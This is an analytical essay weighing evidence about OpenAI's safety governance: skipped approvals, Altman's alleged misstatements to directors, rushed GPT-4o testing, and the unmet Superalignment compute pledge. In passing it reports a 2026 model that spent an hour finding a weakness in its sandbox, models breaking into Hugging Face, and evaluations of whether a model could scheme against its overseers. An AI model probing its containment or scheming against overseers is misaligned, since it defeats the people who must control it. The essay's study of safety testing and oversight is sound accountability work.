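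Microsoft admitted that the test took place without approval but did not confirm that OpenAI had objected. The claim that OpenAI objected rests on the *New Yorker*'s reporting, and it is convenient for OpenAI, which would prefer the public to blame Microsoft.

### A skipped approval is not proof of danger

The missing approval shows that nobody completed a required check, but the Deployment Safety Board might have approved the test if Microsoft had asked.

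An early GPT-4 may have been riskier than the model OpenAI later released. Altman described months of work between the two versions. Red-teamers had identified concerns, including about weapons, and OpenAI had then trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A version from 2022 might have lacked some of that training. But Microsoft may have added its own filters, and a search engine might have used the model for only a small part of its answers. Without knowing the test's configuration, nobody can say how much protection users had.

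Sydney's behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks. Semafor reported that early testers had complained about the chatbot before it became notorious, which suggests that Microsoft missed a warning. But Microsoft had been running its chat feature in India on older models since 2020, so a user who encountered a rude chatbot in 2022 may not have been talking to GPT-4. Saunders and Kokotajlo themselves listed the Indian test and the Bing chatbot's threats to users as two separate incidents.

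The argument for concern about the test rests mainly on precedent. Companies set up approval boards so that a partner in a hurry can't release a dangerous model. If Microsoft could skip the board when the stakes were low, it might also have been able to skip it when they were high. This argument doesn't require that anyone in India was harmed, but it does depend on the weakness still existing, which the public evidence about the test doesn't show.

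### What Altman told OpenAI's directors

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it very hard for the board to judge whether those processes worked. Warren and Trahan quoted the former directors' related complaints of "withholding information" and "misrepresenting things that were happening at the company".

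The allegation is hard to check in that form because it lacks a process and a date, both of which are in Hagey's book. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a published excerpt from the book, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

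The first of these would be a misstatement and the second an omission. The first could be checked against the committee's minutes, which should show how many enhancements it had approved by the time Altman spoke. If they show only one, he was wrong, though he might have been careless or mistaken an informal yes for an approval. The omission is harder to judge, because a chief executive does not tell directors everything. But directors whose duty was to see that the company developed AI safely would expect to hear that its main partner had bypassed a safety check.

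These were private conversations, so Altman could have misled the directors without misleading the public. But they bear on his public description of OpenAI's governance. In May 2023, he told the Senate that a nonprofit governed the company, that each director had a legal duty to further its mission, and that this structure kept OpenAI focused on that mission. Directors can only keep a company focused on its mission if they know what it is doing. If Toner is right, their oversight was already weaker than Altman made it sound.

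Her account of the three enhancements is specific but unconfirmed, and it appears to come from one side of a bitter dispute. Microsoft's admission about India supports only the part about the missing approval. That means there was something to tell the directors, but it doesn't establish that Altman kept it from them.

### The law firm's review

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, replied to Toner by citing the law firm WilmerHale's conclusion that concern about product safety had not led to Altman's removal. After Altman returned, a committee of new directors had hired the firm to review the events that led to his removal. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the former directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust. They also ruled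 out concerns about product security, the pace of development, the company's finances and its statements to investors, customers and business partners as reasons for the removal, and found that Altman's conduct did not require it.

The reply does not address Toner's claim that Altman gave the directors wrong information about safety processes, because the lawyers were explaining why the directors removed him. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because he misinforms them about safety reviews, even if they don't think any particular product is dangerous. On that reading, the lawyers' conclusion and Toner's complaint are both correct. The directors' stated reason for dismissing Altman, that he had not been consistently candid with them, also fits this reading.

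OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether the safety committee had approved three enhancements or one, or on the Indian test. The lawyers may well have looked into both, given how many documents they read. But the investigation produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's account of the *New Yorker* article, so outsiders have only the summary that OpenAI chose to publish.

The review gives some reason to doubt the stronger claim that the directors dismissed Altman because he was about to release something dangerous, since experienced lawyers with access to the evidence rejected it. But their conclusion does not answer a question about honesty, although OpenAI has used it as though it did.

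### Sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

More details came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, and a jury rejected it the following month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In a recorded deposition, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the testimony most relevant to release approvals.

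Murati said in a deposition that Altman had once told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board that reviews models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), which draws on The Verge's report of the testimony.

Murati is a first-hand witness to what Altman told her, but she is a good witness to what the lawyers had decided only if she asked them or saw their advice. Her answer is serious evidence that OpenAI's chief executive gave a senior colleague a false reason for skipping a safety check. It does not establish that the model skipped review, since somebody may have noticed the mistake and sent the model to the safety board anyway.

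Murati and Toner both describe Altman making a false claim about a safety body's approval, in one case that it had been given and in the other that it was unnecessary. They describe different occasions, so neither confirms the other's facts, but the resemblance makes each account somewhat more believable. They also wanted different outcomes. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026) reported that Murati had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his removal. Her complaint was that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

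Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Her testimony supports Toner's account that directors learned too little, but it concerns what the company told them and does not show that anyone skipped a safety review.

Several of these witnesses had a stake in the outcome or ties to someone who did. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI. Zilis works for another of his companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati now runs her own AI company. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had backed Altman's removal, assumed OpenAI was paying his lawyers, according to a comment published with *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. That would, if anything, have given him a reason to soften his testimony about the company.

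Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility during cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). A jury may reasonably trust a witness less if his colleagues call him deceptive, but Altman's general reputation is poor evidence of what the Deployment Safety Board approved on a given day.

*OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reported that several witnesses for OpenAI, including its "chief futurist", disputed the claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments for profit. They could be right about the company as a whole even if Murati is right about one model. Testing her account would require the legal team's advice and any message in which Altman described it. Testing Toner's would require the joint committee's minutes,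 which both Microsoft and OpenAI should be able to produce.

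## The testing of GPT-4o before its release

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound, in May 2024. It was the first major launch under the company's Preparedness Framework, a published policy for testing models for catastrophic risks before release. GPT-4o did go through OpenAI's safety tests, but there is a dispute over whether the company rushed them to meet a launch date and, if so, whether that broke a promise.

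### The promises in force in May 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI and several other companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised internal and external red-teaming for every major new model, with particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, bias and a model's ability to copy itself. They also promised to publish a report on each significant release, covering the safety tests and the model's limitations. Companies have a duty, according to the introduction, to make sure their products are safe "before introducing them to the public". The document sets no minimum length for the testing and no deadline for the report.

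It is fair to judge the launch of GPT-4o by the White House commitments, because OpenAI cited them in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's abilities and risks, and a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model to comply with them. OpenAI did not argue that GPT-4o fell outside the commitments, though it might have. The commitments about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and GPT-4 is one of the examples of that frontier. OpenAI wrote in the card that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, though it was better with images, sound and other languages.

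OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December 2023, was much more detailed. It worked like this:

1. OpenAI tracks four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy or improve itself. It rates each as low, medium, high or critical.
2. The Preparedness team first tests the model without safeguards. It tests the base model, with prompts tailored to the danger, and also versions "fine-tuned" (given extra training) for a particular kind of misuse. It repeats the tests as often as needed to catch any significant change in ability.
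3. The team runs the same tests on the model with safeguards in place.
4. It enters both sets of ratings on a scorecard and reports to the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair sends the case to OpenAI's leaders with possible next steps.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. The board of directors can reverse it.
6. OpenAI may release a model only if its rating with safeguards is medium or lower. It may develop a model further only if that rating is high or lower.

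Independent auditors were also supposed to check the scorecard, but OpenAI let the advisory group, the leaders and the board decide how often. The leaders could make decisions without the advisory group.

The framework set no minimum testing time, so OpenAI could have completed all six steps in a week without violating the framework. An accuser would need evidence to show a breach, either that OpenAI skipped a step or that it did one so badly that the result was meaningless.

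### What the *Washington Post* reported

The *Washington Post* published its investigation on 12 July 2024, and the Sun Journal reprinted it. The reporters relied on three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. The *Post* did not say how many of them were current or former employees. One said "we" when describing the tests, which suggests this person worked at OpenAI at the time.

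According to the three, some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Before testing began, OpenAI invited staff to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the model. One of the three complained that OpenAI had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process."

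The *Post* reported that employees had expected GPT-4o to pass and were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new procedure as an afterthought. None of this amounts to a claim that the model was dangerous, and that restraint makes the account more believable, since a source who wanted a scandal could have hinted at a hidden danger. But the remark about failing at the process does not identify a step that OpenAI skipped.

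Saunders had also complained of hurried testing, under his own name. In a podcast interview, he described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date. That September, he told the Senate under oath that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour, but he also credited the company with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

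He did not tie his sworn complaint to a particular model. He had left OpenAI about three months before GPT-4o came out, so he could not have witnessed the tests in May. His testimony is evidence that the company habitually rushed, which makes the *Post*'s account more plausible, but it is not direct evidence of what happened that week.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held told the *Post* that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch had been "stressful for our teams". She said the company had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future.

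A representative of the Preparedness team, whom the *Post* did not name, confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week. He said this was long enough to complete them, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed".

He also described how the team had prepared. In April, when he realised time would be short, he agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team began dry runs a few weeks before the launch and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

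The representative did not think the team had skimped on the tests. But he said the company was rethinking its approach because this was "just not the best way to do it", and that afterwards the team had said, "Let's not do it again."

The one-week testing period and the pressure on staff are both confirmed, although the source who confirmed the testing period was anonymous. Whether a week was enough is still disputed.

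The fallback plan weakens the complaint about the party. If OpenAI had an earlier version it had already tested, its leaders could reasonably expect to launch something in May whatever the results of the new tests. But the plan also suggests that they did not intend to move the date, since a bad result would only have changed which version they released.

The warning to the Safety Advisory Group is more troubling than the party. A team can prepare tests in advance so that they run quickly, but preparation helps much less with interpreting a surprising result quickly, which was the group's job. If the tests had produced such a result, the group would have had to recommend what to do in the time left before a launch that staff already knew about.

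The five senators' July 2024 letter to Altman, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, cited the *Post*'s article. The senators asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release, and whether it would let the US government test its next foundation model before deployment. They also asked for documents on how it planned to meet the White House commitments. They did not ask how long OpenAI had tested GPT-4o or which tests it had completed.

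OpenAI's reply, as Bloomberg reported it, was mostly about the future. Kwon pointed to a new safety and security committee that was reviewing the company's processes. Altman added on social media that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next foundation model. Neither point addresses the complaint about the week in May.

### What the system card shows

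OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. Its main results in the four risk categories were:

| Risk | Result | Rating before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | With ten attempts at each hacking challenge, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
| Biological threats | 69% on a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | Low |
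| Persuasion | Its political texts were no more persuasive than professional human writing overall, but did better in 3 of 12 comparisons | Borderline medium |
| Autonomy | No successes in 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and surviving on its own | Low |

OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium overall, because the framework uses the highest of the four ratings, and medium was low enough for release. The rating also matters for any claim that GPT-4o exceeded one of OpenAI's risk thresholds. By the company's account, the model's text crossed the threshold from low to medium persuasion, but only a move from medium to high would have barred its release. The framework defined high as the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent", which is far greater than that of an op-ed.

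The card also shows that the disputed week was only part of the testing. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June. OpenAI wrote that it ran the Preparedness evaluations throughout training and development, with "a final sweep before model launch". If the week in May was that final sweep, Held's description of the testing as "extensive" and the sources' account of a rushed week could both be accurate.

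OpenAI did not date the individual tests in the card, however, and some probably took place after the launch. In one study of the model's voice, researchers asked participants about their political opinions again a week after they had heard it, so that study alone would have taken longer than the week of testing. OpenAI had held back the voice output, so it did not need to finish the study by May. But the card does not show how much of the evidence the Safety Advisory Group had when it made its recommendation.

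Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released it with text output. This did not break the White House commitments, because the red-teamers had started before the launch. But METR's and Apollo's tests could not have influenced the decision to release the text version.

Their results do suggest that the decision was sound. METR gave GPT-4o 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and research, and found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. Apollo thought it unlikely that the model could scheme against its overseers in a catastrophic way. A model can score badly either because it is weak or because the testers did not try hard enough to draw out its abilities. METR's separate tests make the second explanation less likely for autonomy, but not for biology or persuasion.

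### Testing time in 2025

After OpenAI promised to allow more time, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough tests with fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quoted a current tester who called this "reckless".

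The six months for GPT-4 and the "days" in the newspaper's report are probably not directly comparable. The six months Altman described to the Senate included time spent improving the model as well as testing it, while the "days" are the time that evaluators had with a model. The reduction in testing time may still have been large, but these two figures don't measure it.

OpenAI confirmed that it had shortened its evaluations, and said it had done so by making them more efficient, partly through automated tests, according to a copy of the *Financial Times* article posted by Goldbach (2025). The company said it tested models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The loss of thoroughness that the eight sources described therefore remains disputed.

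Comments by METR, an experienced outside evaluator, on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, are better evidence on thoroughness because METR was judging its own work. It warned that it had tested the models "over only three weeks" and that more thorough evaluations would probably reveal more abilities or relevant risks, according to Architecture & Governance's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*. The warning does not show that OpenAI's own tests were too short, because OpenAI may have tested for longer than METR did.

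The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model saved during its development, and then kept improving the model before release. A former technical employee called this bad practice. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the models it released. Running the same dangerous-capability tests on both versions would show whether that was true, and automation should make this easy.

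### Adler's claim about fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities and later challenged its mental health claims, was more specific. He said OpenAI might not be keeping its promise to test versions of its most advanced models that it had fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse.

A general-purpose model may perform poorly at a dangerous task, such as the laboratory work behind a biological weapon, only because nobody has trained it for that. Someone who stole the model could do that training. A company can estimate the worst that others could do with its model by fine-tuning the model for such tasks before testing it.

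In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler credited OpenAI as the only company to promise this kind of testing, but found limited evidence that it had kept the promise. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that OpenAI, in its safety report on the newer o3-mini, mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o that could solve a particular biological task, but gave no such results for newer models.

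OpenAI seems to have done some of this work on GPT-4o. For the biology tests, it trained a research-only version that would not refuse dangerous questions. This is a useful test, but it is less than the framework described, because removing a model's refusals shows what it already knows, while fine-tuning it for a task can make it better at that task.

Adler's claim is easier to check than most because both the promise and the safety reports are public. The reports alone don't prove that OpenAI skipped the tests, since it might have run them without publishing the results. But when the *Financial Times* asked OpenAI about the criticism, the company replied that there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning, and that it was confident its methods were the best it could do. If OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions of the newer models, it could have given a much better answer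 by saying so.

OpenAI's best defence in the 2023 framework is a passage that mentions "fine-tuning or other domain-specific enhancements", such as tailored prompts. On its own, this passage might have allowed the company to use prompts instead of fine-tuning. But in the framework's section on the scorecard, OpenAI said it would test both base models with tailored prompts and fine-tuned versions. If it tested o3-mini with prompts but not fine-tuning, it broke its own policy, however sensible its reasons. The public evidence suggests it probably did, but only OpenAI's test records could confirm this.

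Within days of the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI published a new version of the framework. Adler objected that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Fortune (2025). Other experts praised the company for clearer risk categories and more attention to newer threats, such as models that evade safeguards. OpenAI may have dropped the requirement because it had failed to meet it, or because it had concluded that such tests were not worth doing. In either case, the change could not excuse any failure to test o3-mini, because OpenAI had released that model under the old wording.

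The new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also makes it harder to accuse the company of breaking a promise about testing. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the framework requests some evaluations but requires none. On this reading, the chief executive can decide whether anyone tests for a risk, who does the testing and what resources they get.

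This reading may be too strict. The new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company does not release a model that reaches the "high" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI can hardly follow that rule without finding out which models have reached the threshold. It also promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. But neither statement commits OpenAI to a particular test or a minimum amount of testing.

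### Short tests and poor tests

The steps OpenAI took before GPT-4o's launch show how a team can do a lot in a week. Dry runs let the team fix technical problems in advance, evaluators in several cities can work at the same time, and computers can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight. The team can also use results from earlier versions to decide where to look. And if a model fails every autonomy task by a wide margin, another month of the same tests is unlikely to change its rating.

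Other testing is hard to speed up. Researchers who want to know whether a model's arguments still influence people a week later have to wait a week. Red-teamers need time to invent new attacks, and engineers have to retest the model after fixing a weakness. Models that work alone for long periods also need long tests. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. A tester who stopped the model after twenty minutes would have missed this.

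More testing time doesn't help if a company runs the wrong tests. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler wrote that OpenAI had failed to notice that ChatGPT was flattering its users because it had not run the right tests. Adler (2025) nevertheless called for a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI so that a careful company would not fall behind a hasty one. A minimum would reduce the pressure of a launch date, and outsiders could check it more easily than the quality of the tests, but a company could still spend the period on easy tests.

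Repeating the tests on the same version of GPT-4o without a deadline would be the most direct way to find out whether a week was enough time. The week was probably enough if testers with two months and full access reached the same ratings, but not if they found a dangerous ability that the first team had missed. METR's work was a partial check of this kind, covering only some of the risks.

OpenAI's test plan from before the launch would also help. If the team completed everything on it, the representative's claim that the week was sufficient would be much stronger. If the team dropped tests, cut the number of participants or left odd results unexplained, the anonymous source who said the process had failed would have a good case. The dates matter as well, because the Safety Advisory Group could hardly have weighed the results properly if it received the last of them on the eve of the launch.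 Test results with and without safeguards would also be useful. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* points out that a model may look safe only because it is not very capable, in which case a good result is no evidence that its safeguards would work on a more capable model.

OpenAI's thresholds are open to interpretation, so even complete records would not settle every case. After the company's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, experts asked whether the models had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". An expert told Fortune (2026) that it was unclear whether the flaws in that attack met this standard, or whether a model would also have to find more severe flaws, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

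## The promise of 20% of computing power for Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power ("compute") to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Former staff say the team set up to do this research got far less. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the 20% was a share of and when the company had to deliver it.

### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, a post of 5 July 2023 by the new team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The pledge appears twice, in slightly different words. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI says it is starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than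 humans to do what humans intend. OpenAI gave itself the same four years to solve the problem.

Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI could have used the same processors to train its next model or serve paying customers, so it was promising to give up something valuable.

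### Why the team needed computing power

Alignment researchers test most of their ideas by training AI models or running them many times. Both require large numbers of specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). A team without enough GPUs has to test its ideas on smaller models or leave them untested.

The Superalignment team's plan needed an unusual number of GPUs. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it on a large scale. To build it, the team planned to train AI systems that would help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, and to run automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the models. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its methods caught them. This last step takes a lot of compute because each test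 requires training a model, and a small model may not misbehave the way a large one would.

### A fifth of what

News reports described the pledge differently from the start. The South China Morning Post presented it as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, while The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described it as 20% of "today's secured computing power".

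On the broad reading, OpenAI owed alignment research a fifth of all the computing power it had at any time, including chips it acquired later. The phrase "20% of compute" in Leike's tweet suggests this reading. But the reading doesn't fit the announcement well, because "secured to date" limits the pledge to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

On the narrower reading, OpenAI promised a fifth of that July 2023 stock over four years. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the stock, but suppose, for illustration, that it was 100 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour. The company would then have had to provide 20 million GPU-hours by July 2027, or 5 million a year (5% of the stock) if it spread them evenly. The team lasted a little over ten months, so about 4 million GPU-hours, or 4% of the stock, would have been due by the time OpenAI closed it.

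That the computing power would be spent evenly is only an assumption, and the team apparently didn't know what schedule applied. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation (Kahn, 2024), quoted a source who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. According to this source, nobody told the team whether it meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or perhaps 1% or 2% for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last of these schedules, OpenAI would have owed the team less than 2 million of the invented 100 million hours by May 2024.

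The source's first version, 20% each year, makes sense if "compute" meant the chips themselves rather than an amount of chip time. OpenAI would then have had to reserve a fifth of its July 2023 chips for alignment researchers for four years, starting on the first day. The announcement is also compatible with this version, which would have given the team several times as much computing power as the even schedule.

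### What the team's members said

Kahn published his article on 21 May 2024, four days after Leike announced his resignation. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI had never given the team the promised computing power. They spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company or both.

By their account, the team received its GPUs through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests, even though the team's total budget never came close to 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati answered Kahn's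 requests for comment.

All of Kahn's sources said the team never got anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That would be true even if OpenAI had been exactly on time, because only about 4% was due by May 2024 on the even schedule.

The refusals are stronger evidence. If OpenAI was behind on its promise, it could easily have caught up by granting the team's requests, but it repeatedly turned them down. A single refusal would mean little, since research teams usually want more chips than they get and a company may have none to spare. But OpenAI had publicly reserved a share of its computing power for this team's work, so it had more reason to grant these requests than ordinary ones.

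The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

When he resigned, Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that it was getting "harder and harder to get this crucial research done". He had co-written the pledge, but here he complained only of a shortage and did not say that OpenAI had broken it. Saunders, who had worked under Leike, was no more specific when he told the Senate under oath that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after "struggling to get the resources they needed".

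Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former member, said more bluntly that OpenAI had broken the 20% commitment, which he described as a key part of recruiting many people to the team. He said this in an interview that the blogger Zvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI had urged machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch" when it announced the team. Those who did so because of the 20% had a stronger complaint than members of the public who had only read about it.

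Aschenbrenner had a grievance, because OpenAI had dismissed him. He, Leike or Saunders may also have been among Kahn's six anonymous sources, so there may be fewer than nine separate witnesses. Still, members of a research team know from their own work when they can't get the chips they ask for, and several of them described the same problem, which corroborates the shortage. The team's exact share of computing power is less certain, because fewer people would have seen company-wide figures.

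### When the shortage began

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to remove Altman. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman was reinstated, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over its GPUs. Aschenbrenner also said the change came after November, when, by his account, OpenAI replaced some people and changed its priorities.

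One source disagreed and said the team had struggled to get computing power from the beginning. The timing matters because it helps show whether OpenAI meant to keep the promise when it made it. If the trouble started after the boardroom fight, OpenAI may have made the pledge sincerely and then lost interest. That is harder to believe if the trouble started earlier, though even a sincere company might take a few months to move chips from other projects.

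### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had replied to Leike's posts by thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work" as the stakes rose with each model. They emphasised rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was developing and do less theoretical work on future ones. That strategy may be defensible, but it doesn't explain what happened to the promised 20% of computing power.

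At the end of July 2024, OpenAI answered more directly in its reply to the five senators who had written to Altman. The company denied ever promising the computing power to the Superalignment team in particular. Altman made the same point on social media.

The announcement's wording gives this denial some support. In the fuller version of the pledge, OpenAI dedicates the computing power to "solving the problem". In the next sentence, it calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but adds that "we expect many teams to contribute". If other teams used large amounts of computing power on the same problem, OpenAI could have kept its promise even though the Superalignment team had too little.

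But the problem in question was the alignment of superintelligence. OpenAI wrote in the same post that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse and bias, so the company can't fairly count the processors it used to make ChatGPT safer towards the 20%. It is also hard to see which other teams could have used most of the promised share, because Leike had said at the launch that most of the previous alignment team had joined Superalignment. The opening version of the pledge mentions the new team and the 20% in one sentence, which would have led most readers to connect them.

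### The figures that emerged in 2026

In April 2026, the *New Yorker* reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation. OpenAI does not appear to have published its own figure.

Older chips are slower and usually have less memory, so if the 1% to 2% is a share of the number of chips, it overstates the team's share of OpenAI's computing power. An old chip may be good enough for a small experiment but poorly suited to training a large model.

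The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 revealed more about the Superalignment team's standing than about its budget. Sutskever testified that the team's work was the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). His view deserves some weight because he had been OpenAI's chief scientist, but he was describing his own team and now runs a competitor.

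Under cross-examination, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, agreed that commercial AI products need massive amounts of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her answer complicates the case against OpenAI on this point, because the Superalignment team's leaders had thought their part of the mission needed a great deal of computing power. Press coverage of the trial does not appear to include a figure for the team's share.

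### Whether OpenAI broke the promise

On the broad reading, which requires ignoring the words "secured to date", OpenAI clearly fell short. A team with 1% or 2% of the company's computing power had at most a tenth of what it was due, and no plausible amount of alignment work elsewhere would have made up the difference.

OpenAI probably also fell short if it owed a fifth of its July 2023 stock in even instalments. In the invented example, the team should have received about 4 million GPU-hours by mid-May 2024. OpenAI would have had to use 200 million hours in ten months, twice its entire July 2023 stock, for that to be 2% of its use, and four times the stock for it to be 1%. This is possible because OpenAI was acquiring chips quickly, but it seems unlikely, particularly if the July stock included capacity that the company had ordered but not yet received.

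The result is similar if OpenAI promised 20% of its chips for the whole four years. Its total computing power would have had to grow at least tenfold before 2% of it matched 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023.

A back-loaded schedule could explain the figures. If OpenAI meant to provide only 1% or 2% of the July 2023 stock in each of the first three years, the team may have received everything due by May 2024. Such a schedule would have been sensible, because the team intended to use vast amounts of computing power after it had built an automated researcher. Reserving all those chips while about 25 people were still working out how to build one would have been wasteful.

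Nobody seems to have told the team about such a plan, which weakens this defence. The team's leaders would have needed to know when the processors were coming to plan their research, and a source who knew the team's work said it had never learned how the 20% would be divided. OpenAI told the senators that the promise had not been to the team, which is a different defence from saying that most of the computing power would come later. A schedule may have existed in a budget document, but the public evidence makes it more likely that OpenAI announced the 20% figure without deciding how to deliver the computing power.

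The evidence corroborates the allegation that OpenAI gave the team far less than 20%. OpenAI probably broke its promise, but this is unproven. Its quarterly allocations from July 2023 to May 2024 and a list of the computing power it had secured by 5 July 2023 would settle most of the remaining dispute. Records of other teams' alignment work would show whether its reply to the senators had any factual basis.

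### What happened to the pledge after the team closed

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", according to Fortune (2024). Leike resigned a couple of days later. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

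According to the Mendocino Voice's account of Campbell's testimony, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her own AGI Readiness team and the Superalignment team. May is the better date for the Superalignment team, since Kahn reported its closure that month. Campbell or the newspaper may have treated two reorganisations as one.

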